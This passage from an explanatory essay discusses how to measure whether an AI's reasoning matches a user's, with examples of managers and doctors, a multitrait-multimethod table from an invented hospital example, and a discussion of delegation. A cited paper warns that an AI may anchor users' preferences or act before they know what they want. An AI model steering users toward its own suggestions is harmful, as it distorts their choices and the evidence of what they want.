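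Suppose the manager sees that she chose the elite graduate in 30 of 40 pairs, and says that elite graduates write better applications. If the AI records this as her endorsed rule, it may be adopting a reason she has only just thought of. The researcher can test the reason with new pairs in which the other applicant writes better. If she still picks the elite graduate, writing was not the reason. The researcher should also record her views before she sees the pattern, and ask again a few weeks later. If the reason predicts her new choices and she still endorses it weeks later, it describes how she decides and wants to decide, even if it began as a rationalisation.

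### Users who have not made up their minds

Keswani and colleagues note that people sometimes need time or experience to work out how they want to decide. A newly promoted manager, for example, may not have settled how much a candidate's university should count, so her report and her choices may disagree without either being wrong.

In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that most alignment methods treat what a user wants as fixed and try to uncover it with better questions. They warn that an AI may carry out a request before the user knows what she wants, or leave her satisfied with a result that serves her badly in the long run. The AI's first suggestion may also anchor her later thinking. They offer a review and worked scenarios, but don't measure how often these problems occur.

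Anchoring is a particular problem for measuring cognitive alignment. If the system fits a rule to the new manager's first ten choices and shows it to her, she may adopt it, and the match will improve because she has moved towards the AI. A researcher could test for this by showing half of the new managers a draft rule that favours experience and the other half one that favours test results. If each half later endorses the rule it saw, the endorsements are weak evidence of what the managers would have chosen for themselves.

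An unsettled user's answers should also vary from week to week, whereas the experienced manager keeps favouring elite graduates. While a user is unsettled, it makes sense for the AI to lay out the options and leave the decision to her. The match should not be scored until she has settled.

### Combining measures

Keswani and colleagues leave open which combinations of evidence work best. Psychologists have a standard way to test whether agreement between methods means anything, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. Otherwise the scores may reflect the method more than the trait.

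In an invented example, two hospitals measure how closely an AI's reasoning matches each doctor's and how much each doctor trusts the AI. Both hospitals measure match and trust with a questionnaire. They also measure match by calculating the overlap between the AI's rule and the doctor's, and trust by counting how often the doctor accepts the AI's advice without opening the patient's file. The table shows the correlations between these measures across doctors.

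| Pair of measures | What they share | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated match and calculated overlap | Trait | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Rated trust and observed reliance | Trait | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Rated match and rated trust | Method | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Calculated overlap and observed reliance | Method | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rated match and observed reliance | Neither | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rated trust and calculated overlap | Neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |

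Hospital A's questionnaire fails the test. Its ratings of the match correlate much more strongly with its ratings of trust (0.60) than with the calculated overlap (0.25). Doctors there may be reporting a general liking for the system, or ticking high numbers out of habit. At Hospital B, both correlations between measures of the same trait are higher than all the others, so its ratings seem to contain some information about the match.

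If the AI's explanation leaves out age and every doctor's rating is a point too high as a result, the test's correlations stay the same. Hospital B can therefore tell which doctors match the AI best, but not whether any of them match it well. Conversely, if all the doctors have nearly the same overlap with the AI, the correlations will be close to zero even if every rating is accurate.

Methods can also agree because they share a fault. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) compares this to two thermometers left in the sun, which are both wrong but agree more closely with each other than with a thermometer in the shade. It argues that two versions of the implicit association test looked more valid than other tests because they shared a fault in this way.

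Suppose there is a 50% chance that a doctor ignores age. A method gives the result "ignores age" for 90% of doctors who ignore it and 20% of doctors who use it. If the method gives that result for this doctor, the probability that she ignores age rises from 50% to 82%. If a second method with the same accuracy and unrelated errors gives the same result, the probability rises to 95%. But if the second method always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 82%.

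A questionnaire and an interview can be wrong in the same way, because both depend on what the doctor believes about herself. Likewise, an AI's written reasoning and the weights it reports both depend on what it puts into words. A doctor's choices and her use of an information board are more independent of each other, but if she knows that someone is recording both, she can avoid looking at age on the board and avoid using it in her choices. The calculated overlap can be misleadingly high if the hospital fits a doctor's rule to cases in which she had already seen the AI's advice, because a doctor who simply accepts that advice will seem to reason exactly as the AI does.

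### How much evidence the stakes call for

For a music recommender or a meeting scheduler, it is probably enough to ask users a few questions about particular suggestions and count how often they overrule the system. The questions capture how the system seems to users, and the overrides show whether they act on that impression. A false match does little harm, and most users will notice a bad song.

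Comparing how a doctor and an AI rank kidney patients requires evidence other than their own descriptions of how they do it. For the doctor, this evidence is a rule fitted to choices she made without the AI, with process tracing if two rules fit equally well. For the AI, it comes from changing one fact about a patient at a time and seeing how the ranking changes, or from building the system around a rule that anyone can read. The doctor's report is still necessary because only she can say which of her habits she wants the AI to follow. She should say this after seeing where her choices conflict with her stated rule.

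If these sources disagree, the hospital can limit what it delegates while it finds out why. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when an AI's values differ from the user's, being willing to delegate whatever decision comes up requires near-perfect alignment. Few systems are likely to meet that standard, but the hospital could let the AI rank only the kinds of patients for which tests show that it follows the rule the doctor endorses, and leave the others to her.
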